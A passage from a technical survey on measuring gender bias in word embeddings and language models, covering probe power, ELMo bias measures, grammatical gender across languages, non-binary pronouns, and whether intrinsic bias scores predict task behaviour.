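| 1,000 | 0.54 | 7% |

Suppose an analyst probes 100 sentences, 10 of which contain a gender marker, in a model that encodes the marker perfectly. The best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.9/2 = 0.595, which is below the 0.63 required for significance. The analyst will usually find "no significant signal", just as they would for a model that encodes no gender at all. They should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. With 1,000 sentences and the same 10% share, the threshold would be 0.54, clearly below 0.595.

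The analyst can work out the sample size in advance. An 80% chance of detection with cross-validation requires about n = 4/(AUC − 0.5)² sentences, where AUC is the best value the formula allows. That is about 450 sentences for a marked share of 10% and 1,700 for a share of 5%. Real probes need more sentences than this, because in Hai and Li's simulations a probe that had to learn from the data needed 2 to 2.5 times the marked share that the theory gives for an ideal one. If the sample is large enough and the AUC is still at chance, the analyst can conclude that the vectors contain no linear signal of the size the test was designed to detect, though they may contain a smaller one.

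### From marker words to stereotypes

The fall from 1.000 to about 0.7 results from the design, because neutral sentences have random labels, which no classifier can predict. An analyst who can identify the marked sentences could drop the others. The formula is more relevant when labels come from outside the sentence, such as the writer's gender, and only some sentences provide a clue.

Another limitation is that five of the six models date from 2018 or 2019 and have at most 1.5 billion parameters, while the sixth has 7 billion. The formula for σ₀ holds for any model, but the factor of 1.4 comes from random vectors with 64 and 768 dimensions, so it would need to be measured again for larger hidden states.

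These probes detect a marker word, not a stereotype. To test for stereotypes, Hai and Li applied the marker-trained gender probes to the unmarked sentences about sixteen occupations. They also trained new probes on the stereotype labels of these sentences. The AUC was 1.000 in every model, and they conclude from this that the hidden states fully encode occupational stereotypes.

The perfect score does not support that conclusion. They kept each context in one fold, but every occupation appeared in five contexts, so the same occupations were in the training and test sets. A probe can memorise the labels of sixteen occupations, whatever those labels are. Random labels would probably also give an AUC close to 1, so selectivity would be close to zero.

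The marker-trained probes give better evidence, because each occupation appeared equally often with male and female markers in their training data. But Hai and Li calculated their p-values, at most 0.000024, as if the 160 sentences were independent. If sentences about the same occupation get similar scores, the sample is effectively nine male-stereotyped and seven female-stereotyped occupations. In that case σ₀ is 0.15, and an AUC has to exceed 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.87) and BERT (0.82) exceed this threshold, but the lowest score, 0.69, does not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.70, a study would need about 50 occupations, half with each stereotype.

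## Reading the measures together when they disagree

In 2019, Basta and colleagues applied five measures to ELMo and got conflicting results. Compared with word2vec, direct bias and cluster accuracy were much lower, classifier accuracy was somewhat lower, and the neighbour correlation for occupations was higher. Much of this disagreement comes from how they took and compared the measurements, which can also produce mixed results in other contextual models.

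### Five measures on ELMo

Basta and colleagues took their sentences from the English half of a news collection prepared for WMT18, a 2018 machine translation contest. That half has 464,947 lines and about ten million tokens. They computed the gender direction from gender-swapped sentence pairs, and measured direct bias on sentences that contained an occupation but no word from the ten gender pairs. For clustering, classification and neighbours, they drew one random sentence per word and repeated each experiment ten times.

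They did not measure any static embedding themselves. The static figures in this table come from Bolukbasi and colleagues and from Gonen and Goldberg.

| Measure | word2vec | Hard-Debiased | ELMo, average | ELMo, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias | 0.08 | 0 by design | 0.03 | |
| Cluster accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% | 69.1–71.3% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 85.56% | 83.33–88.43% |
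| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.89 | 0.80–0.96 |

The ELMo preprint misreports three of these static figures. It swaps the accuracies for predicting gender, giving 88.88% for the original embedding and 98.25% for the debiased one, where Gonen and Goldberg report the reverse. It also gives the neighbour correlation in the original embedding as 0.774, where they report 0.747. Neither error changes whether ELMo scores higher or lower than the static embeddings.

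The fifth measure is the variance explained by the first component. The first component stood out in ELMo, but less than in word2vec, and Basta and colleagues took this as a possible sign of less bias. That inference is weak, because this measure doesn't detect stereotypes and noise from the sentences lowers the first component's share of the variance.

They concluded that ELMo reduces bias on three measures but preserves or even amplifies it on the other two, the classifier and the neighbours. They recommended that future work on debiasing contextual embeddings focus on those two.

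### Direct bias and the size of the vectors

Part of the fall from word2vec's 0.08 to ELMo's 0.03 reflects a lower chance level. Word2vec's score is 1.7 times its chance level of 0.046. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) explains that ELMo's upper layers hold 512 numbers for each reading direction, or 1,024 in all. That puts ELMo's chance level at 0.025, so its score is 1.2 times chance. Word2vec's raw score is 2.7 times ELMo's, but relative to chance it is only about 1.4 times as high.

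Even this assumes that Basta and colleagues used a single layer, which they don't specify. If they joined all three layers into one vector of up to 3,072 dimensions, the chance level could be as low as 0.014, and ELMo would score 2.1 times chance, above word2vec. If the layers were exact copies, joining them would leave every cosine unchanged, and the chance level would stay at 0.025. The layers overlap in content, so the true chance level for joined layers lies between these two values. Finding it would require drawing random directions in the actual vectors.

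Basta and colleagues suggest that direct bias fell because ELMo gives an occupation a different vector in each sentence. Direct bias could fall this way without any change in the stereotype. Suppose the vector for "nurse" has length 1 and a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction, and the sentence adds a part of length 1 at right angles to both. The vector's length grows to 1.41 and the cosine falls to 0.057, although the vector still extends 0.08 towards the female side.

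A single gender direction may also miss part of what ELMo encodes. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 400 sentences with a gendered word, swapped the gender, and ran PCA on the resulting changes in the vectors of occupation words, which gave two main components. In a plot of selected examples, the first separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the second separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". If ELMo encodes the gender of the context separately from the stereotype of the occupation, a direction estimated from pronouns could capture the first and miss the second. Direct bias would then be low even though occupations with the same gender stereotype stayed close together.

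There is little evidence for this. The plot shows only a few sentence pairs, and subtracting one version of a sentence from the other removes anything "nurse" contributes equally to both, including a fixed stereotype. A better test would be to project a long list of occupations onto the second component and compare the scores with human ratings.

### Clusters, classifiers and borrowed labels

The "male" and "female" labels for clustering and classification came from word2vec, so the ELMo scores measure how closely ELMo's gender associations match word2vec's. A model with equally strong but slightly different stereotypes would score lower than word2vec. The analyst could score a second static embedding, such as GloVe, with word2vec's labels to find out how much of ELMo's drop comes from the labels.

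ELMo scores 70.1% on clustering and 85.56% on classification. A likely reason for the gap is that using one random sentence per word adds variation, which hurts k-means more than a trained classifier. The labels can't explain the gap, since both tests use the same ones. The choice of words can't explain it either, because the clustering test uses the 1,000 most extreme words and should be the easier of the two.

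K-means accuracy can change even when the vectors contain the same gender information. Suppose that female words average +1 on one coordinate and male words −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each gender. A second coordinate depends only on the sentence, for instance whether it is about politics. A good classifier uses only the first coordinate and scores 84%. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, k-means splits the words by gender and also scores 84%. If the standard deviation is 2, k-means splits them by the topic of the sentence and scores 50%.

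Sentence noise could still explain why clustering is less accurate than the classifier, even though accuracy ranged only from 69.1% to 71.3% over ten runs. Every run contains the same amount of noise, and with many words its effect on overall accuracy varies little between runs. Averaging each word's vectors over many sentences and clustering again would test this. If accuracy rises towards the classifier's, noise was the main problem.

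Another check is to cluster the vectors in ELMo's lowest layer, which are free of noise from the surrounding sentence. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) points out that this layer is a lookup table with one vector per word, and finds a strong gender direction there using only "he" and "she". However, ELMo computes these vectors from a word's spelling, so k-means might group words by form, and a low score would not be conclusive.

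Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier on ELMo. Their support vector machine predicted a person's gender from the occupation word's vector in sentences such as "the engineer went back to her home". It was right for 95.1% of men and 80.6% of women, an average of 88%. This result looks similar, but it shows that the pronoun's gender affects the occupation word's vector, not that the occupation carries a stereotype.

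The accuracy gap between men and women may be a form of bias. Zhao and colleagues note that male pronouns outnumber female ones by 5.3 million to 1.6 million in ELMo's training text. But the test set had only 62 sentences before they added gender-swapped versions, so the gap amounts to about nine sentences. A classifier boundary slightly too far towards the female side would also raise accuracy for men and lower it for women. AUCs don't depend on where the boundary lies, but comparing them would not give a separate score for each gender. Moving the boundary until the two error rates match would show how much gender information there is overall.

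### Neighbours from a short list

The neighbour correlation of 0.89 is the only result on which ELMo scores higher than word2vec, but the two models' scores come from different tests. Gonen and Goldberg searched for neighbours among 26,189 words of all kinds, while Basta and colleagues searched only among occupations. In the full vocabulary, the neighbours of "nurse" can include words like "ward", whose projection may be so small that its label is almost random. Occupations often have clearer stereotypes, so their labels are less noisy. Without a word2vec score on the same list of occupations, the difference between word2vec's 0.747 and ELMo's 0.89 is not evidence that ELMo amplifies bias.

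A short list causes another problem, which appeared when the team repeated the study on more texts. *Extensive study on the underlying gender bias in contextualized word embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2020) covered several kinds of English text and different ELMo layers. Basta's doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing* (2022), gives results for four collections: TEDx talks, WMT news, medical abstracts from PubMed, and European Parliament debates (Europarl). The scores are for ELMo's top layer.

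| Text | Direct bias | Cluster accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Neighbour correlation | Occupations in neighbour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEDx | 0.031 | 67.9% | 87.1% | 0.16 | 144 |
| WMT news | 0.028 | 66.4% | 83.0% | 0.97 | 114 |
| PubMed | 0.021 | 79.4% | 85.2% | 1 | 68 |
| Europarl | 0.050 | 68.4% | 86.0% | 0.92 | 142 |

The neighbour test started from the 100 most female and 100 most male occupations and used k = 100. PubMed had only 37 of the female and 31 of the male occupations, fewer than k in total, so every occupation had all the others as neighbours. Because no word is its own neighbour, each female occupation had 36 female neighbours and each male occupation had 37. The number of female neighbours therefore depends only on the word's own label, and its correlation with the label has an absolute value of 1 whatever the vectors contain.

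The news text had 49 female and 65 male occupations. Each occupation's 100 nearest neighbours come from the 113 others, so between 51 and 65 of them must be male. Even if the genders were completely separate, a female occupation would have 52 male neighbours and a male one 64. The correlation of 0.97 describes the order of the counts within this narrow range and doesn't show that female occupations have mostly female neighbours. Using fewer neighbours, such as 10, would let the share of male neighbours vary much more.

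The 2019 paper does not state k or the number of occupations. Its lowest correlation, 0.80, has a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, which requires at least about 175 occupations, so the problem was probably milder in that paper.

### What changed in the later study

Basta's advice changed between 2019 and the thesis. In the thesis, Basta calls the gender direction and direct bias the most reliable measures, since they depend less on special word lists, and recommends dropping the neighbour measure when a text has few occupations. Basta also says that clustering and classification reveal differences better but depend on words that were biased in word2vec.

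The case against the neighbour measure is convincing, but the case for direct bias is less so. With ELMo as the model for all four texts, direct bias ranged from 0.021 to 0.050, a factor of 2.4. This is almost as large as the factor of 2.7 between ELMo and word2vec that led to the original conclusion. Direct bias for PubMed was below the chance level of 0.025, although PubMed had the highest cluster accuracy. Classifier accuracy varied much less, from 83.0% to 87.1%.

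Part of the variation in direct bias comes from the mix of occupations, because the average is taken over sentences and common occupations count more. In Europarl, five occupations ("citizen", "advocate", "judge", "minister" and "president") account for roughly a third of the 19,821 sentences used, and "citizen" alone occurs 2,408 times. Averaging within each occupation first and then across occupations would weight each occupation equally, as the word2vec score does.

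The random choice of sentences also affected some results far more than in 2019. Over ten runs, cluster accuracy in PubMed varied by 22 percentage points, and the neighbour correlation in TEDx varied by 0.3. The TEDx figure may understate the effect, because words like "receptionist" occur there only once or very rarely, leaving few sentences to choose from.

Together, the results show that ELMo's vectors contain much of the information behind word2vec's gender labels. They don't show whether ELMo is more or less stereotyped than word2vec. That comparison would need the same occupations, the same k and a random baseline for both models.

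### Removing components one at a time

Kresin and colleagues made the measures disagree on purpose, which makes the causes easier to trace. They ran PCA on the vector differences between gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten over 93%. They then removed the components both cumulatively (the first k together) and one at a time, and measured direct bias, WEAT and the damage to the embedding after each removal.

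Removing the first component reduced direct bias to nearly zero, while removing any other single component hardly changed it. Kresin and colleagues see this as strong support for the idea that direct bias lies along one direction, but both results follow from the definition if g is the first component. Direct bias is the average size of w · g, and subtracting (w · g)g from w makes w · g zero. The other components are at right angles to g, so removing them can't change w · g.

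The same result would follow if g were the wrong direction. It could be wrong here because Kresin and colleagues describe their difference vectors as centred across pairs. Their formula is correct for uncentred differences, but centring can give the wrong direction, and the fall in direct bias would not reveal the mistake.

An informative test would measure direct bias along a second direction, h, estimated from gender pairs not used for g. Suppose that g and h have a cosine of 0.6, and a word has a projection of 0.2 on each. Removing the word's component along g lowers its projection on h to 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.08, which is 40% of its original value.

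WEAT changed slowly and irregularly, sometimes rising when another component was removed. Kresin and colleagues infer that the associations it measures are spread over many dimensions. The algebra shows why a rise is possible. For unit vectors, the difference between the two target sets' associations is

S = (x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the average vectors of the target sets, such as career and family words, and ā and b̄ are those of the attribute sets, such as male and female names. Each component contributes the targets' difference along it times the attributes' difference along it, and this product can be negative. If the first three components contribute 0.05, −0.01 and 0.02 and the rest of the space 0.09, S starts at 0.15. Removing the three in turn gives 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09. (Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after each step would change these numbers slightly.)

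Kresin and colleagues measured the damage from debiasing by how far the average vector moved and by the share of each word's nearest neighbours that stayed the same. The movement necessarily grew with each component removed, because each removal takes away another part of the vector at right angles to the parts already removed. The share of unchanged neighbours fell overall, although its definition does not guarantee this. They conclude that no single amount of debiasing is best for every embedding and measure.

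Removing random directions would also be a useful control here. In 300 dimensions, removing ten random directions moves a unit vector by about √(10/300) = 0.18. Only damage beyond this level is specific to the gender components.

### Which check to run next

Before interpreting a disagreement, the analyst should score all the models on the same words and compare each score with a random baseline computed from the same vectors. The table lists patterns of disagreement that may remain after these checks.

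| Pattern | What could produce it | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bias near chance, cluster and classifier scores high | Debiasing removed only g; g misses the stereotype; the labels follow topic | Project the words on a direction from unused gender pairs, then repeat the tests within one field, such as medicine |
| Direct bias high, cluster accuracy near 50% | All vectors share a part along g; k-means found a larger difference than gender | Centre and standardise the vectors, then look at signed projections and cluster sizes |
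| Cluster accuracy low, classifier accuracy high | Sentence noise; a larger topic difference; a classifier that memorised words | Average each word over many sentences and cluster again; split the classifier's data by word and compare with random labels |
| Cluster accuracy high, classifier at chance | Too few training words; training words unlike the test words | Calculate the accuracy that the sample size can detect, then train on more words |
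| Neighbour correlation high, other scores low | k too large for the list; only extreme occupations included | Lower k, include all occupations, and report the counts as well as the correlation |
| Explained variance high, direct bias near chance | The model encodes gender in words like "she" but occupations don't lean along g | Train a classifier on gender pairs and test it on occupations with independent stereotype ratings |
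| Explained variance low, direct bias above chance | The pairs disagree; one unusual pair determines g | Compute the cosine of g with each pair's difference, and re-estimate g with each pair left out |
| Direct bias zero after debiasing, WEAT still high | Associations outside g; unusual words in the WEAT sets | Calculate each component's contribution to WEAT and repeat with other word sets |
| One model lower on direct bias, higher on neighbours | Different vector sizes, word lists or k | Repeat both measures with identical lists and k, and express direct bias relative to random directions |

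## Grammatical gender and more than two gender categories

English marks gender on pronouns and a small number of nouns, such as "mother". In Spanish, Italian, German and many other languages, every noun has a gender, including nouns for objects, and articles and adjectives change form to agree with it. The choice of gender is largely arbitrary. The word for "sun", for example, is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German. Word vectors reflect this grammar because they are learned from neighbouring words. Italian "viaggio" (journey, masculine) occurs near "lungo" (long), while "gita" (trip, feminine) occurs near "lunga". A measure designed for English will therefore find male and female associations in words for objects such as tables and bridges.

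### Objects that lean male or female

*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) projects Italian words onto the difference between the vectors for "lui" (he) and "lei" (she). "Secolo" (century, masculine) scored 0.073 and "zuppa" (soup, feminine) scored −0.079. In an English embedding also trained on Wikipedia, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" scored −0.10. Direct bias would therefore count "zuppa" in Italian as nearly as stereotyped as "nurse" in English.

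Grammatical gender also changes the distances between nouns. Gonen and colleagues divided 529 pairs of inanimate nouns into those that share a gender and those that don't, and compared the two groups. As a control, they split the English translations of the pairs in the same way.

| Average cosine | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English translations, split by Italian gender | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
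| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English translations, split by German gender | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The control matters most for German, where the English gap of 0.043 suggests that nouns of the same gender also tend to be closer in meaning. That leaves 0.033 attributable to grammar. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) proposes a similar causal model, in which a noun's meaning influences both its gender and the adjectives people use with it.

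Removing the gender direction set the projections of the Italian nouns to zero but reduced the gap only from 0.057 to 0.049. Gonen and colleagues reduced it to 0.013 by training word2vec with the Italian context words in the feminine only, while the nouns being learned kept their own forms. In German, replacing context words with their dictionary forms brought the gap down to the English level. Small errors in converting the context words can undo much of the reduction. "Delle" (of the, feminine plural) corresponds to the common masculine "dei" and the rarer "degli", so always choosing "degli" leaves a trace of the feminine in the word frequencies. Without a fix for such cases, the Italian method removed 35% of the excess gap instead of 92%.

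The same problem affects WEAT. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word2vec on subtitles in four languages. Career words were significantly associated with men and family words with women in English and Dutch, but not in German or Spanish. But in both German and Spanish, masculine nouns for objects were associated with male words and feminine ones with female words, with an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

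Grammatical gender can hide a stereotype as well as create the appearance of one. When McCurdy and Serbetçi used only feminine nouns in German, the career–family effect became significant, and with only masculine nouns it vanished, though each comparison had just five nouns per topic. Reducing all words to their dictionary forms almost eliminated the grammatical effect, but this also removes social gender. In English, it turned "she" into "he" and weakened the career–family effect.

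If a contextual model's bias scores are the same for every kind of profession, they may reflect grammatical gender instead of stereotypes. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) measured how strongly a German BERT associates professions with words for men and women. The average scores were about 2.1 for female words and 1.4 for male words in all three groups of professions, including the group with about as many women as men. The test sentences used the feminine form of a profession for women and the masculine form for men, so the scores reflect these grammatical forms and not stereotypes.

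### Estimating grammar and social gender separately

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimate two directions for Spanish and French:

1. Run PCA on pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man), as in English. Call the resulting direction p.
2. Collect about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction q along which the two groups' averages differ most, relative to the spread within the groups.
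3. Subtract the grammatical part from p, which leaves the semantic direction s = p − (p · q)q.
4. Project words on both q and s.

The cosine between p and q was 0.389, so the subtraction shortens s to 0.92, and s needs rescaling to length 1. If a feminine noun for an object has a component of 0.3 along q and 0 along s, it scores 0.3 × 0.389 = 0.12 on p, which is higher than the average of 0.08 for English occupations in word2vec. One weakness is that the noun lists also include words for people, such as "woman", which puts some social gender into q, and step 3 then removes it from s.

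In a plot of selected Spanish words, words for objects lay near zero on s. Occupations need a different definition of bias, because "doctora" should be on the female side and "doctor" on the male side. Zhou and colleagues therefore test whether the two forms are equally far from zero. If "enfermera" (female nurse) scores 0.30 towards female and "enfermero" (male nurse) scores 0.10 towards male, the bias is the difference, 0.20. The occupation pairs were symmetric on q, but on s the female forms lay further from zero than the male forms.

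They also summed the cosine associations of each form with gendered words. The male and female totals differed by 3.69 in Spanish and 2.34 in French. The Spanish list has 58 occupations and the French list has 23, so the average difference per occupation is larger in French (0.10, compared with 0.06 in Spanish).

This asymmetry could arise without any stereotype, because masculine forms also refer to mixed groups and to people of unknown gender, which would weaken their association with men in every occupation. Differences between occupations are better evidence of stereotypes. The Spanish asymmetries correlated at 0.45 with the English gender scores of the same occupations, although some occupations, such as "chef", had opposite gender associations in the two languages. Clustering is not an easy alternative because masculine and feminine words may form separate groups through grammar alone,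 as Zhou and colleagues point out.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, apply the idea to four BERT-style models. They use only nouns for objects, about 6,000 each in Spanish and French. After removing a grammatical direction, they measure how much the gap between masculine and feminine nouns shrinks along a semantic direction, and how much of the gap between the male and female forms of occupations remains.

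| Estimator of the grammatical direction | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93% | 82% |
| Linear SVM | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

If the gap compares averages, the difference of means has a built-in advantage, because removing the direction between two averages makes them equal on the training nouns and usually has a similar effect on the test nouns. Still, the 44% is a reason to check how much grammatical gender remains after step 3 of the 2019 procedure.

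Xiao and Li conclude that neutral template sentences give a purer grammatical direction than Wikipedia sentences. When the direction was the difference of means and the nouns were unweighted, templates removed more of the noun gap in all six combinations of model and language. But Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six on the combined score they use for ranking.

### A Dutch model and the gender stated in the sentence

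Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't carry over to Dutch, whose two noun classes, common and neuter, don't correspond to masculine and feminine. Dutch profession names can still mark gender. "Verpleegster" means a female nurse, while the unmarked "verpleger" was historically male and is now used for everyone. Klein and colleagues tested whether the gender stated in a sentence can outweigh a profession's usual gender association.

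One study trained a 12-layer BERT from scratch on 508 books and saved checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, it trained a linear SVM on up to 200 occurrences of each gendered word, keeping all occurrences of a word on the same side of the train-test split. The paper mentions 60 word pairs, but its table of sampled words has 31. It leaves out the Dutch words "zij", which means both "she" and "they", and "haar", which means both "her" and "hair".

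Accuracy rose from 50% to 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off just above 92% around epoch 20. The English LSTM of van der Wal and colleagues levelled off after three epochs, but each of its epochs covered more text. It had processed about 270 million words by then, compared with at least 420 million for this model.

Klein and colleagues showed that no single coordinate is essential. They also found that classifiers using one coordinate recognised male words well on many coordinates but female words on only a few, which they interpret as a male default. But the sample had 5,170 male and 4,798 female occurrences, so a classifier using an uninformative coordinate scores best by always predicting "male". A sample with equal numbers of each would be a fairer test.

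They then built 5,148 sentences from 46 professions, such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). They called a profession stereotypically female if more than half its Dutch workers are women, and counted a sentence as correct if the profession's last-layer vector fell on the side of the subject's gender.

| Subject | Form of the profession | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
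| Male | Unmarked | 93% | 40% |
| Female | Unmarked | 60% | 9% |
| Female | Female suffix | 97% | 83% |
| All sentences | | 82.5% | 43.7% |

The overall figures depend on how many suffixed forms the test includes, so the unmarked rows are more informative. Unmarked names of mostly male professions fell on the male side in 93% of sentences about men and 91% of sentences about women. Unmarked names of mostly female professions fell on the female side in 60% of sentences, whether the subject was a man or a woman. The profession therefore made a large difference and the subject's gender almost none. Suffixes can't explain the difference between professions, because all these names are unmarked.

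Klein and colleagues conclude that explicit cues often don't override learned associations. One possible objection is that they use the sign of the projection without the SVM's constant b, so zero need not be the boundary between male and female. This weakens the evidence for a male default, since a different zero point would change all the percentages. But the choice of zero point doesn't explain why sentences about men and women give nearly the same percentages. If the subject's gender moved the vectors far along this direction, some professions near zero should have changed sign.

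The choice of layer is a more serious problem. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that in models trained like BERT, information about a token's identity decreases through the lower layers and recovers in the top two. The last-layer vector for "loodgieter" may therefore mostly encode which word it is, even if a middle layer also encodes that the plumber is a woman. Klein and colleagues also recommend analyzing each layer, but their reason is to separate grammar from stereotype.

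The direction could also miss a cue that a classifier trained on the occupation vectors would find, as Zhao and colleagues' classifier did in ELMo. A larger model trained on more text could learn to use the subject's gender, since the roughly 26 million words of books used here may contain few women plumbers. The results support only the narrow claim that, in the last layer of this small model, the subject's gender hardly moves an unmarked profession along the direction learned from gendered nouns. They don't show that the model ignores context.

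### Neutral, neither and other genders

All the directions so far run between two poles, male and female, so words that relate to gender in different ways can have the same projection. "Parent", "nonbinary" and "gravel" could all have a projection of 0, although "parent" applies to people of any gender, "nonbinary" describes genders other than male and female, and "gravel" has nothing to do with gender.

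Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extend the 2016 procedure from pairs of words to sets of any size. They subtract each set's average from its members, pool the results, run PCA and keep the first k components. They apply this to race and religion but treat gender as binary. A set covering more than two gender categories could be "he", "she" and "they".

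For example, let "he" be (−1, 0), "she" (1, 0) and "they" (0, 0.9). The average is (0, 0.3), and subtracting it leaves (−1, −0.3), (1, −0.3) and (0, 0.6). The first principal component is (1, 0), with 79% of the variance, and the second is (0, 1), with 21%. An analyst who keeps only the first gives "they" a score of 0 and loses the dimension that separates it from both other pronouns. The second component might reflect number rather than gender, since "they" is usually plural.

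With several components, a single signed number can no longer describe a word's position. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure the size of a word's bias component but not the extremes of each class. Their score for a whole embedding is the average of 1 − cos(t, a) over target words t and attribute words a, so a score of 1 means the average cosine is zero. For gender, the score rose from 0.623 to 0.700 after debiasing. The average can hide unequal treatment, because three groups at 0.9 score the same as one group at 0.7 and two at 1.0.

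Adding a third category is also open to objection in principle, because non-binary genders are not one group and a person's gender can change over time, as Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) argue in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. Pronouns don't identify gender reliably either. Of the 19 non-binary people Dev and colleagues surveyed, 84% used "they" and 32% used more than one set of pronouns. The sample was small, mostly white and familiar with AI, but a few such cases are enough to show that a "they" direction would measure pronoun use rather than gender identity.

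In practice, many of these words have poor vectors. English Wikipedia contained over 15 million uses of "he" but only about 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze", two newer pronouns. Most uses of "xe" referred to an organisation, and "ze" was mostly a Polish word, so their nearest neighbours in GloVe were abbreviations and Polish words.

| Cosine in GloVe | doctor | engineer | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
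| man | 0.809 | 0.551 | 0.616 |
| woman | 0.791 | 0.409 | 0.746 |
| nonbinary | 0.037 | −0.243 | 0.129 |

The low values for "nonbinary" probably reflect how rarely the word occurs near any occupation, so they are not evidence of fairness. Dev and colleagues found a strong difference in sentiment between binary terms and terms such as "genderqueer" (a WEAT score of 0.916), which a test limited to occupations would miss.

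BERT has similar problems. Dev and colleagues gave it sentences with a possessive pronoun and asked it to fill in the matching pronoun in the next sentence. It was right 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze", partly because its vocabulary contains neither word. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that large language models also often split such pronouns into fragments, which makes their representations worse.

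*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) found mostly small or no bias between newer pronouns and male and female words, and attributed this to poor representation of the newer pronouns. Before scoring such a term, the analyst should check how often it occurs in the training text, if that text is available, and whether its nearest neighbours in the embedding space make sense.

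Some models now predict "they" often enough that a he–she scale cannot describe their predictions properly. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten models when there is no other context. For occupations such as "accountant", "architect" and "chef", the most likely pronoun was "they" in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and "he" in the 8-billion-parameter one. On a he–she scale, a model that gives "they" a probability of 90% and "he" and "she" 5% each scores zero, the same as one that gives "he" and "she" 50% each.

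## Whether the scores predict what a model does

Choosing the model with the lower geometric score makes sense only if models with higher scores also show more gender bias when used for a task. To test this, researchers need a second score for bias in the task. Most use a performance gap, such as the share of female nurses whom a program correctly identifies as nurses minus the same share for male nurses. They then correlate the two scores across models or words, or change the vectors and check whether the task results change too.

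### Early tests with WEAT

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study that had confirmed a link between embedding bias scores and what a model does. They trained word2vec and FastText embeddings and used them in programs for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and for detecting hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

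To get embeddings with many levels of bias, they changed either the training text or the finished vectors. They changed the text by deleting some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or some that went against one. They changed the vectors by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to lower the bias, and did the reverse to raise it. They scored each embedding with WEAT and each program by its gender gaps in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

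Across hundreds of trained models, the bias score for the embedding and the bias score for the application had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions and no correlation or a negative one in most. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

Their result covers only WEAT. They said RIPA was worth testing but did not test it, and they did not use direct bias, clusters or probes. They also avoided debiasing methods that remove a gender direction, because these methods leave a word's neighbours in place. They therefore expected such methods to change WEAT without changing the results on the task.

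The correlation was weak partly because of the choice of words. The standard WEAT lists cover careers, families, mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test was about occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the task data. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference, but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even with matched words, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A WEAT score of 0 therefore doesn't show that an embedding is safe to use.

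Cao and colleagues also found little connection between internal scores and model behavior in a 2022 study of contextual models. One of their internal scores was CEAT, a geometric measure that adapts WEAT to contextual embeddings. Others used probabilities. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such comparison, in which the internal score came from the probabilities that models gave to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and the behavior score came from a classifier's ratings of text the models wrote. The two scores used different datasets and different measures of stereotype. Cao and colleagues blamed the weak connection on mismatched measures and noisy data.

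### Tests with probes and direct bias

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested whether reducing bias in the task also lowered the internal scores. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from biographies, using the original training data and three altered versions. Oversampling repeated some biographies and subsampling dropped some, so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men. Scrubbing removed first names and words like "she".

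The two internal scores were compression and CEAT. Compression is calculated from the description length of a gender probe and is higher when gender is easier to extract. The task score below is the correlation, across occupations, between the gender gap in correct predictions and each occupation's share of women.

| Training data | Compression | CEAT | Task bias | Task bias after retraining the last layer |
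|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
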